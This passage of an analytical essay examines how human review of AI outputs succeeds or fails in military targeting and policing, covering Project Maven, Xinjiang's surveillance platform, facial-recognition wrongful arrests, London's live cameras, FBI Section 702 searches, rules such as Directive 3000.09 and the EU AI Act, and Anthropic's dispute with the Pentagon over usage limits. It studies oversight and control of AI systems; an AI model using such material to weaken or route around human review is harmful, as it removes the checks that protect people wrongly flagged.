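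The other obstacle is secrecy, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the number that Maven assisted remains classified. Maven could have raised or lowered the average substantially if it helped with nearly all the strikes, but could hardly have changed it much if it helped with one in ten. The Intercept accepts that other factors contributed and that nobody can draw significant conclusions about the role of AI from such cases. Its headline, which says that civilian deaths rose when the military implemented AI, is accurate about the sequence, but many readers will take it to mean that AI caused the rise.

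Even deaths per strike would miss one way Maven could do harm. If its algorithms find more vehicles and people in the footage, commanders have more potential targets, and total deaths rise even if every strike is as careful as before. To test this, an investigator would need the dates when Maven was in use, the share of strikes that began with one of its detections, and the civilian toll of those strikes compared with the rest. The Pentagon could compile most of this from its own files without revealing how the software works.

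The figures count against the claim that Maven brought a large and visible fall in civilian harm, since no such fall occurred in Somalia. Harm might have been worse without the software, but the data neither support nor refute this.

### The case that AI makes targeting more precise

Precision can mean that a weapon lands where its operators aimed it, that software correctly detects an object, or that the people killed are lawful targets. The Minab strike was precise in the first sense. Shabibi describes an attack that was precise in the second. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers driving home from an olive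 press. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, better detection led directly to the deaths of two civilians, because nobody established who was in the vehicle Maven had found.

The argument for AI concerns the third sense, and Minab is its best example. Semafor's sources blame people for the strike, and Semafor argues that an AI would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Human analysts overlooked public information about the school or did not add it to the database. Software can compare every site on a list with recent imagery, maps and business directories in the time an analyst needs to check a few. Some targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times likewise hope that automatically comparing targets with a service such as Google Maps would flag anomalies for a person to examine. The extra work looks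 modest. If such a check flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 targets, a handful of people could spend an hour on each flag and finish within a day.

It is a good argument for a particular use of AI, namely looking for reasons not to strike.

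## Records from mass surveillance

Police who receive an alert usually have more time than a targeting cell, and they can undo more of their mistakes. A detective can spend a week checking where a suspect was on the day of the crime, and a court can free someone the police wrongly arrested. If human review failed mainly for lack of time, it should work much better in policing. Audits, leaked files, court papers and official counts suggest that it sometimes does, but that reviewers with plenty of time also fail for other reasons.

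### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines a phone app used by police and other officials in Xinjiang, in north-west China, where the authorities may have held up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in political education camps. The app connects officials to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data on everyone in the region and flags people for investigation. A Berlin security company reverse-engineered the app for the researchers. Without a login, the central system remains largely unknown, but the code showed many of the triggers for flagging people and the questions officers had to answer.

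The system could issue an alert if a household used an unusual amount of electricity, someone other than the registered owner bought petrol for a car, a phone dropped off the network, or a person stayed abroad "too long". People also came under suspicion because of their relatives, for example if a relative had taken out a new phone number. Officers had to look for 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. Most of this behaviour has no clear connection with terrorism, and much of it is legal in China. The system seems to have relied largely on simple "if a, then b" rules, so it could produce these results without learning or acting unpredictably.

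For an electricity alert, the officer received the meter reading and the dates, went to find out the reason, and chose one from a menu that included new appliances, renovation, "farmer" and "no explanation". She then had to decide whether the police should investigate further. This procedure compares well with much of the targeting described earlier, because the officer talked to the person, saw the house, and could record an innocent explanation.

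The China Cables, leaked files that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, show the results of such checks. One of these files, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. In that week, the platform sent local governments the names of 24,412 suspicious people.

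| Outcome after checking | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |

Officials detained about two thirds of the people flagged, nearly all of them in the camps. Excluding those they could not yet detain, the share was 87 per cent. The list has no category for people whom officers had cleared, so any such people must be among the 419 with no outcome listed, fewer than one in fifty of those flagged.

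Two other bulletins show how little it took to be listed. *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) covers 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card, and *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) covers 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas.

Officers had trouble verifying the June list. Some of the people had moved away, some had died but other people were still using their documents, and some phones were registered under false names. The regional command treated cases that were hard to check as more suspicious, calling them "risks within risks", where a reviewer elsewhere might have concluded that the data were poor. It ordered more visits and inquiries, and Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official, added a handwritten note telling the prefectures to intensify their examinations. The bulletin did allow a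 flagged public official who had no problem under the rules to clear the matter up with his employer and sign a guarantee.

Experts whom the journalists consulted considered the China Cables authentic, though the Chinese embassy in London called them a fabrication. Some of the categories in the cables also match those Human Rights Watch had already found in the app, such as people who use the identity documents of the dead. The figures cover only one week, and some of the prefecture subtotals do not add up in the English translation, but the discrepancies are too small to affect the overall pattern.

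The officers had independent information and could record innocent explanations, but they cleared few people, partly because the government wanted to detain people. Official documents instructed that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Officers also had reason to fear for themselves if they cleared many people. The app recorded their location when they filed a report and scored how well they performed their tasks, and the campaign detained officials suspected of disloyalty. Officials from ethnic minorities were in particular danger.

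This complicates the earlier argument that automation weakens refusal by reducing the number of people a ruler needs. The system in Xinjiang created a lot of work. The authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch people, and one complained that colleagues' eyes were red with fatigue from keeping up with the platform. The ruler still needed many people, but software made it easier to see which of them weren't cooperating. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, the platform may even have been under meaningful human control, since it responded to the reasons of the people who ran it.

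People who might have wanted to help a flagged person often had no power to do so. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm at a shopping mall a week after his release from detention. He told the police at the station that he had been released because he was innocent. They replied that somebody updated the list every day, and advised him to stay away from public places.

### A wrongful arrest in Fargo

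American police are supposed to treat a face-recognition match as a lead and confirm it by other means before making an arrest. The case of Angela Lipps shows how the police, a court and a jail can all act on a match that nobody has confirmed. The account below rests mainly on the complaint she filed on 15 September 2026. The city of Fargo, North Dakota, admitted in March 2026 that its police had made errors in the investigation. But *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), an article by the face-recognition software seller CaraComp, reports that the police deny wrongdoing in the lawsuit.

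In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and false papers to defraud banks in Fargo and neighbouring West Fargo. Police ran the photograph from a false identity card through Clearview AI, a commercial face search engine, which matched it to Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, West Fargo police rules and state rules both forbid officers to rely on a match alone.

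Police in West Fargo and Fargo then had the same match. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that West Fargo's police declined to seek charges because no other evidence supported the match. The Fargo detective applied for an arrest warrant. According to the complaint, he had not checked Lipps's travel or bank records and had ignored surveillance footage in which the thief lacked Lipps's neck tattoo. 24 Chasa's *American woman spent 108 days in prison because of mistaken AI face recognition*, a Bulgarian report based on Fox News, adds that he did not show the bank tellers a set of photographs.

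A warrant needs a judge's approval, which should have been a second check. But the application allegedly presented the match as a positive identification without disclosing that nobody had verified it. A judge who sees only what the detective chose to include can do little to test that claim.

Federal marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail and says nobody interviewed her. North Dakota then held her on eight felony charges. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December, after she produced bank statements showing she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home, her car and her belongings.

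Time pressure explains almost none of this, because the detective had weeks between the thefts and the arrest, and the evidence that cleared Lipps was available throughout. West Fargo's refusal shows that an officer with the same match could recognise that it was not enough. The detective had effective control, because he had time, other sources and the authority to wait. If the complaint is accurate, he did not use that control, so blaming him is fairer than blaming the operators at Three Mile Island, who had a misleading instrument. The case also shows how slowly institutions can correct a mistake, since Lipps was in custody for more than five months even though a bank statement could have settled the question.

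In other cases, more of the fault lies with the department. In 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, a casino's software matched Jason Killinger with a man banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a driving licence with his photograph. The arresting officer, who was new to the job, phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and settle his identity with fingerprints. To explain the licence, the officer suspected that Killinger had conspired with staff at the state's vehicle department. He later testified that the arrest required corroboration, that there had been none, and that he took full responsibility. He fits Elish's crumple zone better than the Fargo detective does, since his superior ordered the arrest and his department had no written policy on such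 matches.

Florida police arrested Robert Dillon in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. The person police were looking for was reportedly a regular customer there. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* quotes his complaint, which alleges that the officers built a case to confirm the facial recognition match instead of testing it.

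Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, said in September 2026 that there were at least 16 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. The true number is probably higher. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union said that police sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of AI, and a suspect who never learns of a match cannot challenge it. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that 15 of the 23 police departments whose records it examined had arrested people based on matches, without independent evidence. But nobody knows how many searches American police make, so neither figure shows how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest.

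Courts have begun to attach consequences to skipping the check. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective who had allegedly relied on a face recognition match alone, against his department's policy. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling is preliminary, but if higher courts agree, detectives will have a personal reason to look for a second source, which the written policy alone evidently did not give this detective.

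### Live face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police instead use facial recognition cameras on vans or lampposts to compare passers-by with a watchlist of about 17,000 people. If the software finds a likely match, an officer compares the pictures, and colleagues nearby decide whether to stop the person. The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes two alerts at Victoria in May 2026. Officers questioned one man briefly and let him go because the alert concerned court restrictions, not an arrest warrant. They handcuffed the other and took him into custody.

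The table compares London's latest annual report with records from two other British forces. The Greater Manchester figures are totals for five deployments between 19 December 2025 and 14 January 2026, listed in Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026). The British Transport Police figures cover a trial at London railway stations from February to July 2026 and come from Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

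| Force | Faces scanned | Alerts | Known false alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | about 2,000 | 10 | 962 |
| Greater Manchester | about 86,000 | 42 | 0 | 14 |
| British Transport Police | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

London's software gave a false alert for roughly one face in 300,000. The earlier example of mass scanning assumed one in 100, which is why its reviewers had more alerts than they could check and London's do not. The Metropolitan Police keep the rate low by using a short list and a strict threshold for a match. This may cause them to miss wanted people, and the annual figures do not show how many. The railway trial, which took nearly 100 hours of police time, shows that accurate software finds nobody if the people on the list do not pass the camera.

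More recent counts show rapid growth. Police say they scanned 4.2 million faces in London in 2025, and Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports 1,135 arrests for the year. After winning a court case in April 2026, the force reported 12 false alerts for "last year". At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, the system produced 214 alerts and contributed to 121 arrests, twice as many as the year before, according to Arab48's *Facial recognition expands its presence on London's streets* (2026). The force has not yet published its annual report for 2026.

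Officers arrest only some of the people the software flags. About half of London's alerts led to an arrest. In Manchester, a third led to an arrest, a third to some other step, and a third to no action. Officers' judgement explains some of the alerts that did not lead to an arrest, but others merely reflect the watchlists, which include people the police want to check on but not arrest.

The ten false alerts in London are the better test of review. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke briefly to the other six. Officers therefore seem to have caught fewer than half of the errors by comparing the pictures, as we would expect from the face-matching experiments. They caught the rest by talking to the people, which gave them new evidence. The force says that no false alert has ever led to an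 arrest.

This record is impressive, but the count includes only errors that officers noticed. An alert also counts as correct if the face belongs to someone on the list, whether or not that person should be there. Britain's data protection regulator found in a review that forces need to do more to make sure they are allowed to use the images they search. In February 2024, before the period covered by the annual report, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after a false match near London Bridge. He says they kept him for at least 20 minutes and demanded his fingerprints although he had shown them identification. He and the campaign group Big Brother Watch brought the legal challenge that failed in April 2026.

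The comparison with Fargo does not fairly test British police against American police, because they were using different tools. A live camera compares passers-by with a few thousand known people, and anyone it matches is there to answer questions. Clearview searches billions of pictures for the faces most like the one in a photograph, so it will often find a convincing lookalike even if the culprit is not among them. British police also search for matches to a photograph, and at least one such search has led to a wrongful arrest in England. A false match does little harm if police check it before making an arrest, using information the software did not have.

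London police have begun moving some of the work away from the street, monitoring fixed cameras remotely in a six-month trial in Croydon. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Research cited in Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* suggests that an alert changes how officers see the person they are about to stop, which weakens the human check. The results so far come from software that is almost always right and teams that handle around ten alerts per deployment. With many more cameras or a looser threshold, officers would have less time to talk to each person they stop.

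### Face scans and data tools in American immigration enforcement

American immigration agents stop people in the street, as London's police do, but then search very large databases. Since 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection have used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a face and checks it against government records. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used it in the field more than 100,000 times.

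A 2023 Department of Homeland Security directive barred staff from using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement. ICE appears to give matches far more weight than that. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in October 2025 that ICE had told the committee that it treats a match as a "definitive" finding of a person's status and that an agent may disregard a birth certificate. The department says ICE's face recognition app is lawful and uses a high threshold for matches.

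If Thompson's account is correct, the agent has a second source in her hand and instructions that let her ignore it. The Reno officer explained away a driving licence on his own initiative, whereas this agent would have official permission to disregard the evidence. The technology news site 404 Media reported testimony that agents scanned a woman in Oregon twice and the app returned two different names, both wrong. A second scan is a poor check because it uses the same software and records, but in this case the conflicting names showed that at least one result was wrong.

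No official count of the app's false matches appears to be public, so we cannot compare the app with London's system. It is also unclear how often agents let someone go because a document or an answer contradicted the app's result. That figure would show whether the agents' review has any effect.

Other software helps agents decide where to go. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a platform meant to combine data on people the agency wants to deport. In January 2026, 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows potential targets on a map, opens a file on each and scores how likely the person is to live at a given address. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department.

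A high score means that the man probably lives at the address, but it does not show whether he is still liable to deportation or who else will be home when agents arrive. An agent has time to check both before setting out, because a family that has lived at an address for years is unlikely to leave within the hour. But a map with many pins makes it easy to plan an operation around a neighbourhood instead of a person. Agents then meet many people on whom nobody has prepared a file, and checks on the intended target do not protect those people.

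Mistakes in immigration enforcement are also harder to reverse than a mistaken stop in London. Agents can move a detained person to another state within days, far from family and lawyers. In March 2025, the government took three days to deport Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, through what it called an administrative error. He did not return until June, after the Supreme Court had ordered the government to facilitate his release. Face recognition played no reported part in his case, but the case shows how long a court can take to undo a deportation.

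### Searches of Section 702 data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows American agencies to collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. *FISA* (Grayer, 2026) explains that the agencies also collect communications of Americans who are in contact with those foreigners. Staff at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can then search part of the stored data for an American's name, number or email address. A person usually starts the search, and no algorithm has to flag anyone first, but this programme has much better records than the others of what happens when an institution tries to review its staff at scale.

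A court opinion released in May 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches over several years, each run by a person who was supposed to have a proper reason. For example, staff had looked up people arrested at protests after the murder of George Floyd and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Until the FBI changed its systems in 2021 and 2022, searches of its databases included Section 702 data unless the user opted out. Afterwards, users had to opt in, a lawyer had to approve large batches of searches, and staff had to write down a reason for searching for an American. According to the intelligence agencies' annual transparency reports, searches for Americans fell from nearly 3 million in the 12 months to November 2021 to 119,383 in the next 12 months, 57,094 in the next, and 5,518 in the year to November 2024. Much of the first fall is due to a single cyber investigation,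 which accounted for nearly 2 million of the searches in 2021.

An internal FBI audit also found that the share of searches that followed the rules had risen from 82 to 96 per cent. By a rough calculation, better checking reduced the number of improper searches, but the fall in total searches reduced it far more. At 3 million searches, an 18 per cent error rate means about 530,000 improper ones. Cutting the rate to 4 per cent without reducing the volume would have left nearly 120,000. With 119,383 searches, it leaves about 4,800. The audits used samples from somewhat different periods, so these figures are not counts of actual violations.

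The fall in volume also made it possible to audit the searches properly. At five minutes per search, auditing 3 million would take about 250,000 hours, or a year's work for some 140 people. One person could audit 5,518 in about three months. A 2024 law requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve searches for Americans beforehand and the Justice Department to audit them afterwards, which would have been barely feasible at the earlier volume. Most of the earlier searches could have waited a day for review, but there were too many for any staff to examine them all, even with longer delays.

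Critics in both parties want a judge to approve searches for Americans as well. The House rejected such a requirement in April 2024 on a 212–212 tie. The Fargo case suggests that a judge's review adds little if the application omits important facts. Still, having to write an application would discourage idle searches, and courts might be able to handle the volume, which is about 15 searches a day. Officials reply that the delay could lead to deaths in an emergency, though most proposals exempt emergencies.

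The same dispute led Congress to let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, after several short extensions. Shutt, in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*, reports that collection can probably continue without the statute until March 2027, under an existing court certification. Some lawmakers doubted that this would hold and expected litigation.

### The people who review the programmes

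An officer who reviews an alert can find out that the system has matched the wrong person, but not whether it makes that mistake more often with some people than with others. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people in London's false alerts were black. Most of the officers involved will have met only one of the ten. The sample is small, but the imbalance is hard to dismiss. Even if four in ten of the people scanned were black, about three times their share of London's population, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance only about once in 80 times. Someone has to review the cases together to notice the imbalance, and that person needs the power to act on it.

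In November 2026 the British government announced plans for a law on police face recognition and a regulator able to pause deployments (Biometric Update, *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*). The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of the arrests or convictions that result from live face recognition, so the regulator will first have to compile one. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) proposes testing whether staff still notice errors after long use of a system. The regulator could also require this test, because staff get very little practice at catching errors when the software is wrong only ten times a year.

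The United States has had such bodies for longer and has recently weakened several of them. The five-seat Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes and has access to classified records. It can recommend changes but cannot stop a programme. In September 2023, three members recommended requiring court approval to search Section 702 data for information about Americans, and the other two disagreed. President Trump dismissed those three in January 2025, which left the board with one member, two short of a quorum. A judge ruled two of the dismissals unlawful that May, but an appeals court kept the members off the board. Congress therefore debated a surveillance law in the spring of 2026 without the full board's advice, and still relied on its 2023 report.

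Oversight offices inside the agencies have also shrunk or closed. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security put nearly all the staff of its civil rights office on leave. The office's roughly 150 employees investigated complaints, such as those a person misidentified by a face scan might make. After a lawsuit the department said it would continue the work the law requires, with far fewer people. In May 2025 the FBI closed the internal audit office that had measured its compliance with the search rules and moved the work to another division. Immigration agents were beginning to use Mobile Fortify at the time of these cuts, so fewer people were reviewing the programmes as machine outputs increased.

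Other bodies continued to review surveillance under Section 702. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court must approve the rules every year and can refuse, which gives it more power over the programme than the board ever had. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in October 2025 that the FBI was no longer making improper searches on a wide scale. But he described a filter in one of its systems that let staff pick out a particular person's communications from results already on the screen. The FBI had not counted this as a search, so staff had not needed a written reason or a supervisor's approval, and the published totals had not included it. Supervisors could not have caught the problem by reviewing requests more carefully, because they received no requests to use the filter. Justice Department lawyers from outside the FBI found the problem when they examined how the system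 worked.

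## What the rules require of the human

Few rules on military AI are as easy to check as the approvals FBI staff now need for their searches. A supervisor needs time, independent information, training and the authority to stop the system, and others need records that show whether she had them. None of the main texts sets a minimum for all of these. Several apply only to weapons, so they leave out most of the targeting software armies used in Gaza and Iran.

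### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Weapons with autonomous functions must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, notes that this phrase has been central to the American position at the United Nations and that the 2023 revision kept it unchanged. According to the Arms Control Association, neither the original nor the revised version explains what "appropriate" means.

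One argument for leaving the directive's standard vague is that a single standard strict enough for a strike on a house would forbid most missile defences. But the vagueness also means that an officer who has 86 seconds per target can't cite the directive to demand more time.

The directive is more specific about equipment and training. Displays must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and distinguish the operators' actions from the machine's. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained and make sure that they and their commanders understand the system's limits under realistic conditions. That last rule would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, who never learned what the tests had shown. The directive also counts "faulty human-machine interaction" as a possible cause of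 a system's failure, whereas the certification rules for autopilots treat a failed handover as the pilot's fault.

A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request further instructions. However, the rules don't guarantee operators a minimum time to decide, or any source of information apart from the weapon itself. They require data sources to be auditable, but don't require a log of what an operator saw before firing.

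Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before the military fields it. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt from this review. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided that they target equipment. A system like Patriot in automatic mode would probably be exempt, although its supervision failures are among the best documented. It would still have to meet the standards for design, testing and training. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

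The directive covers only weapon systems, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that cues potential targets to an operator. It therefore covers a drone that highlights vehicles on its operator's screen, but probably not a program at headquarters that highlights the same vehicles in the same footage. A lawyer could argue that the program is part of a weapon system, because the Pentagon's definition of that term includes related equipment. Even if that argument succeeded, the directive would not require senior review as long as a person selected the targets.

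This boundary is hard to defend. Bo cites Turek and Moyes, who point out that both kinds of system match sensor data to a target profile and differ only at the point of applying force. She adds that engineers could convert a system that waits for approval into one that doesn't. The directive would require a senior review of that change, but by then officers might have spent years approving the system's proposals without a comparable rule.

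The policy also binds only one department. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to law enforcement and border control.

### American policy in 2026

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon. According to Military Times, it calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military work around current AI. It also sets a goal of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and describes moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The strategy sets no comparable standard for how much time a person should have to check a model's output.

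In April the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for joint targeting, the procedures by which American forces choose what to attack. It is the text that bears most directly on systems like Maven, but the public can't read it. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The supervisor would then move from in the loop to on the loop, where Bainbridge thought people were least able to stay alert.

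The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. It leaves commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for obeying the law of war. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be true of current practice while the doctrine describes future practice. The latest public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018.

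On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. A Military Times report on a 16 September hearing still gave the 2023 text as the current rule. The memorandum requires new testing methods and a curriculum that teaches staff about AI's limitations, both of which could help supervisors. It also requires commanders to "remain responsible and accountable" for lawful use and civil liberties, but does not guarantee that they or their staff will have time or independent information. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), calls the memorandum's treatment of civil liberties "lip service".

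A later order shows how paperwork can favour approval. In September Hegseth told the department to approve counter-drone equipment faster. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo concerns fielding equipment, and the Pentagon says it does not change the rules for operational use. There is also good reason for haste, because drones kill soldiers who have no defence against them. But if a targeting cell worked this way, an officer would have to justify refusing a nomination in writing, but not approving one. Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command is meant to address an acquisition system that has fallen behind technology, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star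 command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general, including decision support. Its signatories agree to train people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. They also agree to keep methods and data sources auditable, and to be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments cover most of what a supervisor needs, except enough time. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and nobody inspects compliance. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a new set of principles. The United States and China did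 not.

The UN talks are narrower and cover only autonomous weapons. States have discussed these since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. That principle secures formal accountability but doesn't ensure effective control, since an officer who signs without looking also satisfies it.

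Later drafts go further, calling for human judgement and control suited to the context, and for limits on an attack's duration, area and types of target. These limits would give control to people who act before launch, which is sensible where nobody could react in time afterwards. But the drafts cover systems that select and engage targets without human intervention, so they leave out software that only proposes targets.

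UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026. In late 2025 more than 150 states supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject, with the United States and Russia among the few opposed. The expert group was to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a text. After twelve years, the talks had produced no binding rule. In December 2024 the General Assembly opened a separate discussion of military AI in general, which is broad enough to include decision support.

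| Text | Legal force | Decision support | Main provision for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon system | Training, a clear display, a way to switch off |
| Joint targeting doctrine, 2026 | Official guidance, unpublished | Yes | Caution against over-reliance |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary | Yes | Training against automation bias |
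| UN drafts | None yet | No | Limits set before launch |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, but postponed | Yes, for high-risk civilian uses | Ability to understand, override and stop |

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements of the five. Article 14 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in policing, migration and border control. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system. They must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

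Awareness of the bias may help, since teaching students about it reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third. But the article sets no minimum time per case and does not require the overseer to have a source of information that the system lacks.

The EU AI Act has one concrete rule for identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. How much this helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. In London, officers seem to have caught about four of ten false alerts by comparing the pictures. If a second officer independently caught 40 per cent as well, 36 per cent of the errors (0.6 × 0.6) would get past both, leaving between three and four of the ten. If the same resemblances fooled both officers, six would remain. Two people looking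 at the same two faces are probably closer to the second case. They could catch more errors if one of them checked other evidence, for example by asking the person's name.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Governments can therefore remove it from the uses in which a false match does the most harm.

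These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of how they are used, including biometric identification systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Act's restrictions on police use of live face recognition in public have applied since February 2025.

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would apply if police later adopted a tool built for an army. A European officer could therefore have a right under the Act to override a program when she uses it at a border, but not when she uses it to propose targets.

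### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier might limit what its customers do where the law does not. Anthropic tried this with Claude, which it provided to the Pentagon's classified networks. According to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company wanted contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology to surveil Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It objected to mass surveillance but accepted most other military uses. Hegseth, whose January strategy had called for "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts, said the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful.

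Anthropic refused, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. The war with Iran began the next day, and the military used Claude in it through Maven.

The government's argument is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses the head of a software company. The government also argues that soldiers need to know a supplier will not withdraw a tool during an operation. Officials said they had no plans for the two uses Anthropic feared, and that the law already prohibited unlawful surveillance.

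Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up. Agencies can buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of any person's life at a scale that was once impractical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI was not yet reliable enough to be used in weapons without a human making the final decision. He also called it contradictory to treat Claude as a security risk while threatening to compel the company to supply it.

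Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the ban and one version of the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April, appeal judges in Washington refused to suspend a second version, based on a different statute, while they considered the case. C4ISRNET reported that a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting by the beginning of October.

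The June memorandum also makes such limits harder for other suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their people depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* interprets this as covering companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The text is less clear, because forbidding a use in a contract is different from being able to block it. The memorandum could also complicate the proposal that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, since a refusal is a way of preventing use.

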